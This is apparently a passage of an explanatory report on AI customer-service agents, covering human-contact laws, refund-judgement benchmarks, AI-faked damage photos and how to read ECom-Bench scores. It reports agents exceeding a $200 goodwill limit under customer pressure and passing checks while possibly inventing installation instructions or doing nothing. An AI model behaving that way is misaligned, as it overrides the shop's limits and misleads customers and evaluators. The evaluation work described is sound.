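California already had a narrower rule for food delivery, the California Legislature's *AB 578* (2025), which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to CX Dive, platforms may use automation first, but must promptly connect the customer to a human if the automation cannot address the problem. Customers can also have a refund sent to their original payment method if their order is wrong or never arrives. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 578 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists Uber among the bill's supporters.

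The food-delivery rule applies when automation fails, while AB 1609 applies when the customer asks for a human. A shop can easily detect a request, but an agent that has wrongly classified a problem as solved won't report a failure. "Promptly" is also more open to dispute than 15 minutes.

Spain's Law 10/2025 covers many more shops than AB 1609. It applies to companies based anywhere that sell to consumers in Spain if, in the previous year, they had at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million (BOE, 2025). It also covers basic services such as energy and transport. Customers of these companies can demand service from a human.

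According to KPMG (2026), companies have until December 28, 2026, to adapt, a year after the law took effect. The law's preamble mentions six months, so a shop that relies on the later date should check the transitional provision. The law firm Monlex advises companies to let customers switch from a bot to a person at any point, including the start.

Law firms also summarise the telephone requirement differently. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) describes an average wait of less than three minutes, while Monlex describes 95% of calls answered within three minutes. A company where 90% of callers wait one minute and 10% wait 15 would meet the first version, with an average wait of 2.4 minutes, but not the second, because it answers only 90% of calls within three minutes.

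The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. The Act sets no limit on waiting time and does not cover shops that sell only their own goods. In China, the Consumers Association can mediate complaints about human representatives who cannot be reached, but it cannot fine the business.

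## Refunds and complaints that need judgement

Some refund requests and complaints have no single right answer. An agent can follow the shop's policy, get every fact right, and still refund one customer while refusing another with the same problem. Checks against the order database will not catch this inconsistency, because either decision leaves valid records.

### What counts as "unused"

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) takes its example from Amazon's return policy: "Items can be returned as long as they are in unused condition". In one test case, a customer wants to return headphones, a wall adapter and a laptop cover 11 days after delivery. The customer tested the headphones for about two hours, used the adapter once and never opened the cover. All the packaging is intact.

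The cover is easy, but an agent could justify three different decisions about the headphones:

- A full refund, because nobody can judge headphones without trying them, and these show no wear.
- A partial refund, because the shop can no longer sell them as new.
- A refusal, because two hours of use is use.

Suppose the headphones cost $100 and the shop can resell them for $80. A full refund leaves the shop with the $20 loss, while an $80 refund passes it to the customer. If the shop refuses a refund, the customer is stuck with headphones they don't want. The policy doesn't specify who should bear the loss, so the agent has to decide.

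Other clauses are unclear because they don't specify what happens if a customer breaks them. One requires returned goods to have their tags, seals and original packaging, but doesn't specify whether a missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund. Another forbids combining items from different orders in one return. A shop could fix each clause by adding a sentence. "Unused" is harder to clarify because customers can reasonably test some products, such as headphones, more than others, such as toothbrushes.

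### How often agents disagree

DRIP-R contains 40 return tasks based on such clauses. Borkakoty and colleagues combined each task with 10 customer personas, which differ in personality, income and way of speaking, to make 400 scenarios. A language model plays the customer. A conversation can end in a full refund, a partial refund, a refund to a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, an escalation, or the customer giving up.

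The researchers tested four models as agents. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and they reached four different outcomes in 13.3%.

These figures don't show how often agents would disagree in an ordinary shop, because the researchers looked for difficult cases. They ran 60 candidate tasks three times each, kept the 35 whose outcome varied, and added five whose outcome did not. Requiring four models to agree is also a demanding standard, but even GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other only 21.1% of the time on a sample of 98 scenarios. Two agents picking outcomes at random, in the proportions seen across the whole test, would agree about 20% of the time.

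The same model often changed its own decision too. The researchers ran the 98 scenarios three times and compared the runs in pairs:

| Model | Runs that agreed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6% |

With GPT-5, a customer who closed the chat and started again would have got a different outcome about two times in three. Some of this variation arose because the simulated customer's messages also changed from run to run. GPT-5 generally scored higher than GPT-4.1 for how it handled the conversation, so a shop can't assume that a better model will be more consistent.

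Some of the disagreement may be only in the labels. In one example from the paper, an agent accepts one of three items and records a full refund, but another agent could reasonably record the same decision as a partial refund. In a smaller test with airline cases, GPT-5's outcome varied in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in only 23 after the researchers merged labels with nearly the same meaning.

People disagreed about the tasks as well. Three annotators read 10 of them and marked every outcome that a representative might plausibly choose. They found an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes per task, and disagreed about at least one outcome on nine of the 10 tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks are ambiguous, but weaker evidence about what human representatives would do, because they have to pick one outcome and can ask a colleague what the shop usually does.

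The quality scores call for more caution than the agreement figures because they come from another language model, GPT-5.4. Its classification of a conversation's outcome matched the human label only 56% of the time. The agreement figures don't depend on GPT-5.4, because each agent records its own outcome.

### Complaints with hidden facts

In a return, the agent usually knows what the customer wants. But a complaint may start with an angry sentence, and the agent has to find out what happened before deciding what would be fair. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench to test this. The benchmark has 2,500 scenarios from five industries, and the retail ones come from public complaints to Target and Walmart on the social network X.

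The simulated customer knows the whole story, which averages 291 words, and reveals it gradually in messages of up to 50 words. The agent starts with a summary of the complaint and the company's record. It can offer a refund, compensation for a loss, or a goodwill payment, which is a credit or voucher of up to $200 that the company does not owe but gives as an apology.

A language model then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on three kinds of justice. Interactional justice is how well the agent treated the customer, procedural justice is whether the process was clear and credible, and distributive justice is whether the outcome was fair for the failure and the harm it caused. The retail results were:

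| Model | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive | Average | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 4.02 | 3.73 | 97% | $26.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.59 | 3.39 | 4.06 | 3.68 | 86% | $25.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.17 | 3.11 | 3.63 | 3.30 | 94% | $41.90 |
| GPT-4o | 2.84 | 2.68 | 3.55 | 3.02 | 78% | $30.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.62 | 2.55 | 3.38 | 2.85 | 59% | $28.40 |
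| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.48 | 3.13 | 2.67 | 82% | $11.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.91 | 2.46 | 52% | $29.70 |

Every model scored higher on the outcome than on how it reached that outcome. Customer acceptance is a poor guide to quality, because an agent can win it by giving customers more compensation. Qwen3-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but customers accepted its handling more often, and it gave away 63% more in goodwill compensation.

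GPT-5 judged the conversations in this table and slightly favoured its own. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ranked GPT-5 first when it judged conversations across all five industries. GPT-5 ranked conversations much as human raters did, with correlations of about 0.8.

The agents often offered money too early. Across the five industries, Qwen3-32B made its first goodwill offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, compared with 63% for GPT-4o mini and 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before the first offer, customers had revealed on average only 19% to 26% of the relevant facts. An agent that offers money before asking questions can't know how much the problem matters to the customer, such as whether a late parcel contained a spare cable or a wedding dress. However, the share of facts revealed is bound to be low after one short message, and an immediate $5 credit for a late parcel may be sensible.

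An agent may also offer money to a customer who wants something else. In one hotel case, a customer asked why his booking had vanished without notice. GPT-5 offered him $30, then asked over several messages for details such as whether he had clicked the payment button more than once. He replied that he just wanted a clear explanation.

When Ng and colleagues gave agents the full story from the start, all three justice scores rose and the agents paid moderately more in goodwill. An offer made before the agent knows the full story can therefore be too small as well as unnecessary.

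Written procedures helped more than examples of past cases. These averages cover all five industries:

| Model | No guidance | Past cases | Procedure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.45 | 3.67 | 3.92 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.59 | 2.84 | 2.49 |

GPT-5's average goodwill payment fell slightly, from $53.80 to $52.58, so higher payments do not explain its gain. Most of the benefit disappeared when the agents were given both kinds of guidance. Ng and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble reconciling particular examples with general instructions.

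Training can also help. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on good examples and on choices between better and worse replies raised its score from 2.95 to 3.58. Its average goodwill payment fell from about $86 to $45.

ServiceBench measures little more than how an agent talks through a complaint. The agent has no tools, so it never has to issue the refund it promises. All the companies share one set of rules on payments, and the scenarios don't include any company's own policies. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether a score of 3.92 is better or worse than a trained representative would get.

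### When persistence changes the outcome

In one ServiceBench conversation, a customer had paid $399 for an airport lounge membership that turned out not to cover her trip. Qwen3-32B offered her $50 in goodwill, then $200 after she objected and $300 after two more objections. When she objected again, it went back down to $200, and she left to dispute the charge with her card company. Her case had hardly changed between offers. The $300 offer also exceeded the $200 limit, which existed only as an instruction to the model.

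Ng and colleagues found that agents tended to give in to aggressive customers, and waited for passive customers to take the lead when the agents should have been asking questions. DRIP-R provides weak evidence of a similar pattern. Anxious and extraverted customers got somewhat more favourable treatment relative to the company's interest, and agreeable customers somewhat less. The strongest correlation, for anxious customers, was 0.109, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. With only 10 personas, it is also hard to separate the effect of a personality trait from other differences between the customers.

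Even a modest effect of persistence on refunds is unfair if it is systematic. Suppose 100 customers receive tables with the same scratch, and the agent offers each of them $10. Seventy accept, and the other 30 keep complaining until they get $40. The shop has paid $1,900, enough to give everyone $19, but the customers who took the first offer got about half of that for the same damage.

Persistence deserves some attention, because a customer who keeps writing may have suffered more or may be trying to correct a mistake by the agent. Human representatives give in to pressure too. But an agent can treat a new fact differently from a repeated demand. It should reconsider its offer if the customer adds that the scratch goes right through the veneer, and keep the offer unchanged if the customer only repeats the same complaint more angrily. A shop could require the agent to record the new fact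 that justifies each higher offer.

It has also become easier to keep pressing for a refund. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* quotes an executive at the fraud-prevention company Signifyd, who describes fraudsters using language models to write waves of irate messages designed to extract refunds. An honest customer with a scratched table doesn't have time to write that many.

The agent's instructions can also affect outcomes. In DRIP-R, agents with a "direct" persona refused the most refunds and "very helpful" agents the fewest, for all four models. The description of the very helpful persona mentions bending small rules, so the personas differed in more than tone. A shop that rewrites its agent's persona to suit its brand may unintentionally change how often the agent refuses refunds.

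### Photographs as proof of damage

Many refund decisions depend on a photo. An agent can check whether the photo matches the complaint, as the Mix-ECom tasks require, but a fraudster can fake a photo that matches.

Lu reported in the South China Morning Post that, around China's Double 11 shopping festival in November 2025, some buyers photographed the fruit they had received and used AI to make it look mouldy. One electric toothbrush seller received a picture of a rusty toothbrush. By August 2026, Workers' Daily's *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* reported that some people were making such claims in bulk to get refunds without returning the goods. Small sellers struggled to respond because collecting evidence and waiting for the platform's review took so long.

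American retailers have also reported suspected fake photos of damaged goods. Boll & Branch, which sells expensive bedding, received photos of torn sheets in which the rip didn't look like frayed cotton and one image carried an AI watermark. The company asked for a video call and never heard from the customer again. A review of recent cases found a handful of other suspicious images. The bag maker Bogg sees such photos a couple of times a month. In one case, a customer sent the same picture twice, the second time with a tear added. Boll & Branch's chief executive told Modern Retail that some fakes had probably got through.

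Companies that sell fraud prevention describe a much larger problem. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reports that one of them, Forter, calls AI-generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse. According to Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising*, Forter also found a 15% rise in returns abuse in six months and stopped an $800,000 fraud ring. The ring bought cheap items, sent AI-made pictures of damage, and kept both the goods and the instant refunds. The case shows what automatic refunds can cost, but the "fastest-growing" form of abuse may have started close to zero, and the 15% rise covers returns abuse of every kind. Experts told Modern Retail that faked images were still not the most common technique.

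Refund fraud using AI-generated images is widespread. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists fake damage photos on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have launched detection tools. In April 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked companies about AI-generated submissions from people claiming remedies for recalled products, according to Foley's *When Recalls Go Rogue*.

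The rarer fake damage photos are, the larger the share of photos flagged by detection software that are genuine. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 damage claims, of which 20 are fake, and its software catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine photos. It would flag 18 fraudsters and 49 honest customers. If the agent refused every flagged claim, 73% of the people it turned away would be telling the truth. A flag should therefore lead to another check rather than a refusal.

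Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) lists several checks for AI-generated images. The law firm wrote it for insurers, but a shop can use most of the same methods, such as asking for photos from several angles with a familiar object for scale, the original image file, or a live video call. Debevoise also warns against delaying or denying legitimate claims. Asking for more paperwork may not help much, since fraudsters also use AI to produce fake shipping receipts and police reports.

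The shop can also require customers to return a damaged item before it refunds them. Suppose this costs the shop $12 per genuine claim in postage and handling, and fraudsters give up when asked for the item. If two claims in 100 are fake, returns for the 98 genuine claims cost $1,176. The rule saves $80 in false refunds if the product is a $40 lamp and $978 if it is a $489 duvet set, so applying it to every claim loses money in both cases. It would break even if about 23% of lamp claims or 2.4% of duvet claims were fake.

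This is a reason to ask for returns only in some cases, as Bogg does. Its bags are large and expensive to ship, so it doesn't always ask customers to send back defective ones. When a claim looks suspicious, though, it wants the bag returned before it offers a refund or exchange. Boll & Branch plans to examine each customer's purchase and return history more closely. That history helps identify repeat offenders, but it can't help confirm a first-time buyer's honest claim that a parcel arrived damaged.

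### What a shop can settle in advance

The most direct remedy is a clearer policy. A shop could define "unused" for each type of product, for example by letting customers open and test headphones but not earplugs. In DRIP-R, Borkakoty and colleagues gave agents a specific rule for each ambiguity in 80 of the scenarios, which raised the score for following the policy by 0.26 points out of 5. Instructions that forced a particular resolution worked less well on average, because they sometimes contradicted the model's own reasoning about the case. The researchers measured quality in this test, not agreement, so it is unclear how much more consistent the agents became.

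No policy will cover every case of a scratched table, so the agent needs some discretion within limits. The shop's software should enforce those limits, or an agent may offer $300 when the maximum is $200. The maximum should also depend on the order, because a $200 goodwill limit is far too high for a $12 pack of light bulbs. Counting earlier payments to the same customer toward the limit would stop someone from collecting the maximum every week.

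Precedents can make decisions within those limits more consistent. The shop saves the facts, outcome and reason for each difficult case, and the agent looks for similar ones. But the agent may copy a bad decision many times, and the ServiceBench results suggest that adding past cases to a good procedure can make an agent worse. It may be better to let employees use the precedents instead. When the same question keeps coming up, they can turn the answer into a rule and give the agent only the rule.

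Human review makes most sense for expensive claims and for any decision that amounts to accusing a customer of fraud. A small group that records its reasons would handle unclear cases better than whichever representative is free. The DRIP-R annotators disagreed with each other, which suggests that representatives may be inconsistent too.

The shop could find unclear cases by having the agent decide each refund three times before it replies, and sending the case to a person if the decisions differ. With GPT-5, about two thirds or more of the DRIP-R scenarios would go to a person, though far fewer ordinary returns should. The method takes extra computing, and it won't catch an agent that consistently refuses refunds for opened headphones.

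## Reading an ECom-Bench score

ECom-Bench measures how well an agent resolves requests from customers of online shops that sell home appliances and furniture. In its headline result, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in all three attempts on only 9 of the 53 tasks (17%). With so few tasks, a few lucky or unlucky conversations could change the score noticeably.

Wang and colleagues presented the benchmark in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. All the models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

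### Real requests and partly invented data

Wang and colleagues work at Xiaoduo AI, a Chinese company that makes customer-service software, and at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Trained customer-service staff read real conversations, picked out the problem each customer wanted to solve, and turned it into a standard task. The mix of tasks is meant to match real business, but the researchers also added some variations by hand. Of the 53 tasks, 18 involve images, such as a screenshot of a lower price. An agent that failed every image task could still score up to 66%.

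A task can contain several requests, like the earlier one about a price drop, an installation and an invoice. There is no partial credit, so the agent must get every request right. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each request right would complete only about 66% of tasks with four independent requests.

The agent has 21 categories of tools, for jobs such as finding product information, changing orders and handling returns. Some tools combine several operations, and others work only in a fixed order. One tool sends an image to a separate model, which describes the image.

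Another language model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, plays the customer. It follows a persona that describes the customer's emotions, patience, attention to detail, trust, awareness of consumer rights and way of asking questions. The researchers created hundreds of these personas by having a language model analyse real conversations.

Language models also generated the shop's records from the company's internal data, because the real records are commercially sensitive, and people then reviewed the generated records. So although the requests are real, the customers' messages and much of the data are generated. The tasks are probably easier than the same work in a shop, because the operations are simplified and the small database gives agents fewer orders and products to confuse.

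### What the three checks miss

After each conversation, ECom-Bench checks the database, the agent's lookups and the words in its messages. Each check can pass a bad conversation or fail a good one.

| Check | What it requires | How a bad conversation can pass | How a good one can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database state | The final records match the answer key | The agent made the right change without the customer's consent | The customer accepted a different but reasonable solution |
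| Required lookups | The agent called certain information tools | The agent ignored or misread the results | The agent found the same facts with another tool |
| Keywords | The agent's messages contain certain words or numbers | The right number appears in a false sentence | The agent expressed the same fact differently |

All the models failed the database check more often than the other two checks, probably because a write action requires the right tool, order and values. Yao and colleagues, who use a similar check in τ-bench, point out that a conversation that passes may still not be good. In their example, an agent registers a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which leaves the final database correct but breaks the policy.

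A database check can also pass an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In some tasks the customer asks for a change that the rules forbid, so the correct database is the unchanged one. ECom-Bench's lookup check should fail such an agent on any task that requires a lookup.

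The lookup check also catches some lucky guesses, such as a correct statement about a parcel whose record the agent never opened. Wang and colleagues treat this check mainly as a test for hallucination, but it only shows whether the agent called the tool. An agent can fetch the correct delivery date and then tell the customer a different one.

Keyword matches are the weakest evidence in an ECom-Bench score because a wrong reply can contain the right keyword. In the price-drop task, the correct refund is 301.35 yuan, the difference between the original price of 2,009 yuan and the new price of 1,707.65 yuan. That number is hard to guess, but an agent that refuses the refund by saying "I can't refund 301.35 yuan" also includes it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that keyword checks handle negation, make it hard to pass by guessing or listing every possible answer, and accept different ways of writing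 the same answer, such as a weekday and its date.

*MemOrb* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Xiaoduo AI, includes two conversations that show how much the checks can miss. In both, the customer complains that a water heater is hard to install and asks for instructions. The customer also wants to cancel a 3,294-yuan order and claim cashback for a product review, with a screenshot as proof.

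In the first conversation, the agent says detailed instructions are missing. It asks the customer to confirm the cancellation before making it, and rejects the screenshot because it can't find the review text. The conversation passes the lookup and keyword checks but fails the database check, presumably because the agent never registers the cashback.

In the second, the agent accepts the same screenshot and passes all three checks. It cancels the order without asking for separate confirmation and gives detailed installation instructions, including how far apart to drill the holes in the wall. If the shop had no such instructions, the agent made them up and still passed. Bad instructions for hanging a water heater could injure someone, whereas missing cashback is easy to correct.

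Sometimes the simulated customer causes the failure. In the failed price-drop conversation, the customer gave an order number that looked invented and asked for an invoice in the name of Zhang San, a Chinese equivalent of John Doe. In a successful conversation for the same task, the customer told the agent to get the contact number from the order. The agent was also partly to blame for the failure, because the standard instructions include the customer's ID and the agent has a tool that can use it to find the customer's orders.

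### How pass^k measures reliability

Many customers bring a shop the same problem, and an agent that solves it for one may fail the next. ECom-Bench therefore runs each task several times and reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced this measure.

If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

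pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

Suppose an agent succeeds on two of three attempts at a task. The three attempts form three pairs, and only one pair contains two successes, so pass^2 for this task is 1/3. Squaring the success rate of 2/3 would give 4/9, but with so few attempts, squaring overestimates reliability on average.

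A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − the average over all tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For the same task, pass@2 is 100%, because every pair contains at least one success. This measure suits programming problems, where a developer can test several solutions and keep one that works. A shop can't do that with refunds, because the first attempt may already have sent the customer a wrong refund.

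Two hypothetical agents show why a shop should look at more than the average success rate:

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Suppose two agents each fail half of the customers. The first never solves certain kinds of request, so the shop can send those to human representatives. The second is harder to deploy because the shop can't predict which customers will have a problem. The second agent still scores much higher on pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

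For a single customer, pass^1 is the relevant figure. A pass^3 of 17% means that the agent solved 17% of the tasks in all three attempts, not that only 17% of customers would get help.

### Working through GPT-4o's result

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 44.03% on pass^1, 26.42% on pass^2 and 16.98% on pass^3. These three percentages are enough to work out how many tasks it solved three times, twice, once or never. Each task contributes to the scores as follows:

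| Successes in three attempts | Adds to pass^1 | Adds to pass^2 | Adds to pass^3 | GPT-4o's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Only tasks solved all three times count towards pass^3, so a score of 16.98% on 53 tasks means that 9 were solved every time. The pass^2 score of 26.42% is equivalent to 14 tasks. The 9 tasks solved every time contribute 9 of those 14, so the other 5 must come from tasks solved twice. Each of these adds a third, so there are 15 of them.

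A pass^1 of 44.03% on 53 tasks is equivalent to solving about 23.33 tasks. Each task was tried three times, so each success counts as a third of a task. The 9 tasks solved three times contribute 9, and the 15 solved twice contribute 10. The remaining 4.33 comes from 13 tasks solved once, which leaves 16 tasks that were never solved.

GPT-4o therefore solved 37 tasks at least once, which gives a pass@3 of 70%. A vendor could truthfully report a score of 17%, 44% or 70% for the same 159 conversations, so the percentage means little unless the vendor also names the measure.

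GPT-4o succeeded in some attempts but not all on 28 tasks, more than half of the total, so it was evidently able to complete them, but not reliably. If its chance of success had been 44% on every task, its pass^3 would have been about 8.5%. The actual figure is twice that because some tasks were much easier for it than others.

Wang and colleagues also ran every task eight times. GPT-4o's average success rate hardly changed, at 43.87%, but it solved only 4 tasks in all eight attempts (a pass^8 of 7.55%). So at least five of the nine tasks it had solved in all three attempts failed at least once in eight. Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 73% chance of solving it three times in a row, but only a 43% chance of solving it eight times in a row.

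### How much 53 tasks can tell

A different set of 53 tasks would have given a different score. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. The method for calculating it produces a range that contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

The simplest way to calculate a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method usually makes the interval too narrow for small benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations. The interval can also include impossible scores. Qwen-VL-Max solved 2 of the 53 ECom-Bench tasks in all three attempts, so its interval would start below zero.

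Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a simple pass rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores on small samples. If p is the share of tasks passed, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For GPT-4o's 9 tasks out of 53, this gives a range of about 9% to 29%. For the 4 tasks it solved eight times, the range is about 3% to 18%. Ranges this wide matter to a shop, because an agent that reliably handles 29% of tasks may be useful for a limited set of requests, while one that handles 9% probably isn't worth the trouble.

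The pass^1 score comes from 159 conversations, with three attempts at each of 53 tasks. Attempts at an easy task tend to succeed together, so these conversations provide less information than 159 different tasks would. Treating the three attempts at each task as a group gives a range of roughly 34% to 54% for GPT-4o's 44% score. Running every task 100 times would measure performance on these 53 tasks very precisely, but would do little to show how the agent would handle other tasks.

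These ranges also assume that the tasks are a random sample of the requests an agent will get. ECom-Bench's tasks reflect one company's conversations and the problems its staff chose, so another shop should expect more uncertainty than the formula gives.

### The other models

The counts below follow from the published percentages in the same way as GPT-4o's.

| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | Solved 3 times | Twice | Once | Never |
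|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.03% | 26.42% | 16.98% | 9 | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 38.99% | 23.90% | 16.98% | 9 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.48% | 21.38% | 15.09% | 8 | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| Doubao-Pro-Vision | 20.75% | 13.21% | 11.32% | 6 | 3 | 9 | 35 |
| Qwen-Max | 15.09% | 8.81% | 5.66% | 3 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Moonshot-V1 | 14.47% | 7.55% | 5.66% | 3 | 3 | 8 | 39 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 8.18% | 4.4% | 3.77% | 2 | 1 | 5 | 45 |

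GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 clearly did better on average than the other four models in the table, but the differences among these three could easily be chance. GPT-4o and Doubao-1.5-Pro each solved the same number of tasks in all three attempts, and DeepSeek-V3 solved one fewer. In the test with eight attempts, Doubao-1.5-Pro had a higher pass^8 than GPT-4o despite its lower average.

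Comparing results task by task would be more precise, because every model was tested on the same 53 tasks. If one model solves every task another solves plus five more, that is better evidence of a difference between them than a five-task gap in their totals alone.

### Should the agent read images itself?

In this test, Doubao-Pro-Vision and Qwen-VL-Max read the images directly. The other five models used a separate vision model from the Chinese company Moonshot as a tool. Wang and colleagues conclude that the separate tool works better, since GPT-4o, which used it, had a pass^3 of 16.98%, compared with 11.32% and 3.77% for the two models that read images directly.

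That comparison changes the language model as well as the way it reads images, so GPT-4o may simply be better at customer service. Comparing models from the same family is somewhat fairer. Doubao-1.5-Pro with the image tool solved 9 tasks three times, and Doubao-Pro-Vision solved 6. For Qwen-Max and Qwen-VL-Max, the numbers were 3 and 2.

These differences are all in the same direction, but they are small. They also cover all 53 tasks, 35 of which have no images, so a vision model could score lower even if it read every image correctly. To find out which design is better, the researchers would have to run the same model both ways and compare its scores on only the 18 image tasks.

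A separate image reader can introduce its own errors. In one of Huang and colleagues' two water-heater conversations, the agent rejected a screenshot file that it accepted in the other. An ECom-Bench score therefore measures the combination of an agent, its instructions and its image reader, and a shop that changes any of them can't expect the same score.

### Angry, impatient and vague customers

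Wang and colleagues also tested whether the customer's persona affects the result. They chose 20 tasks on which personas had a significant influence, used GPT-4o as the agent, and varied the customer's emotion, patience and way of speaking.

| Emotion | Patience | Style | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | High | Clear | 58.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Angry | High | Clear | 55.0% | 38.3% | 30.0% |
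| Calm | Low | Clear | 48.1% | 31.0% | 20.0% |
| Calm | High | Vague | 45.0% | 29.9% | 20.0% |
| Angry | Low | Clear | 46.6% | 29.9% | 25.0% |
| Angry | High | Vague | 45.0% | 29.9% | 30.0% |
| Calm | Low | Vague | 45.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Angry | Low | Vague | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On average, vague customers lowered pass^1 by about 8 percentage points compared with clear ones, and impatient customers lowered it by about 6. This may be because vague customers don't always name the product or fault, and impatient ones sometimes end the conversation before the agent has the details it needs.

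Anger mattered less, with a difference of only about 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues write that angry customers can push the agent to make up answers instead of calling its tools. That may happen in individual conversations, but the averages are little evidence of a large effect. On pass^3, the agent did slightly better with angry customers, scoring 23.75% against 22.5%.

The hardest combination had a pass^3 of 10% (2 tasks) and the easiest had 30% (6 tasks). Their Wilson intervals, about 3% to 30% and 15% to 52%, overlap considerably. The comparison also used only tasks selected because persona mattered on them, so the effect across all 53 tasks is probably smaller.

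The row for angry, patient and vague customers can't be quite right, because it lists pass^3 as 30.0% and pass^2 as 29.9%. An agent that succeeds in all three attempts also succeeds in every pair of them, so pass^3 can't be higher than pass^2.

Rounding probably explains the 29.9%. If the agent attempted each of the 20 tasks three times, every score must be a multiple of one sixtieth, and the nearest possible value is 30.0%. But the 48.1% and 31.0% in the row for calm, impatient and clear customers are too far from any multiple of one sixtieth to be explained by rounding, so some conversations may be missing or the table may contain errors. Neither problem affects the overall pattern, but the decimals aren't very reliable.

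### Later results, and none from 2026

There appear to be no published ECom-Bench results for models released in 2026. The models in the main table are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a shop could buy today. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody can tell from the 2025 figures by how much.

*EComStage* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, and *SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 27. Both papers mention ECom-Bench but use their own tasks. In the similarly named *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run an online shop for a simulated year, and the main score is how much money they have at the end. It doesn't test customer service.

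The latest scores on the original tasks seem to be the ones Huang and colleagues reported in September 2025. They tested MemOrb, a memory system that writes a note after each conversation about what went wrong and what to try next. The agent receives the most relevant notes before later replies. With MemOrb, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking and Doubao-Seed-1.5 both reached a success rate of 94.34% after ten rounds.

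The 94.34% means that the agent solved 50 of the 53 tasks within ten tries, since each new round repeated only the tasks it hadn't yet solved. That figure can't be compared with GPT-4o's 17% or even its 44%. Without the memory system, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking still reached 88.68%, or 47 tasks, so most of the improvement after the first round came from trying again.

The memory system also had an advantage that a shop's agent wouldn't have with a new problem. Its notes could describe an earlier failure on the same task, and the model that wrote them received the scores from all three checks. Huang and colleagues separately calculated pass^k without skipping solved tasks, and the memory system improved that too, which is better evidence that it made the agents more reliable.

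First-round scores are closer to the original pass^1, but they may still differ. DeepSeek-V3 without memory scored 24.53% in the later study and 36.48% in the original one. The later test allowed 12 turns instead of 20, making tasks with several requests harder to finish. It also ran each task only once, so chance may account for much of the difference.

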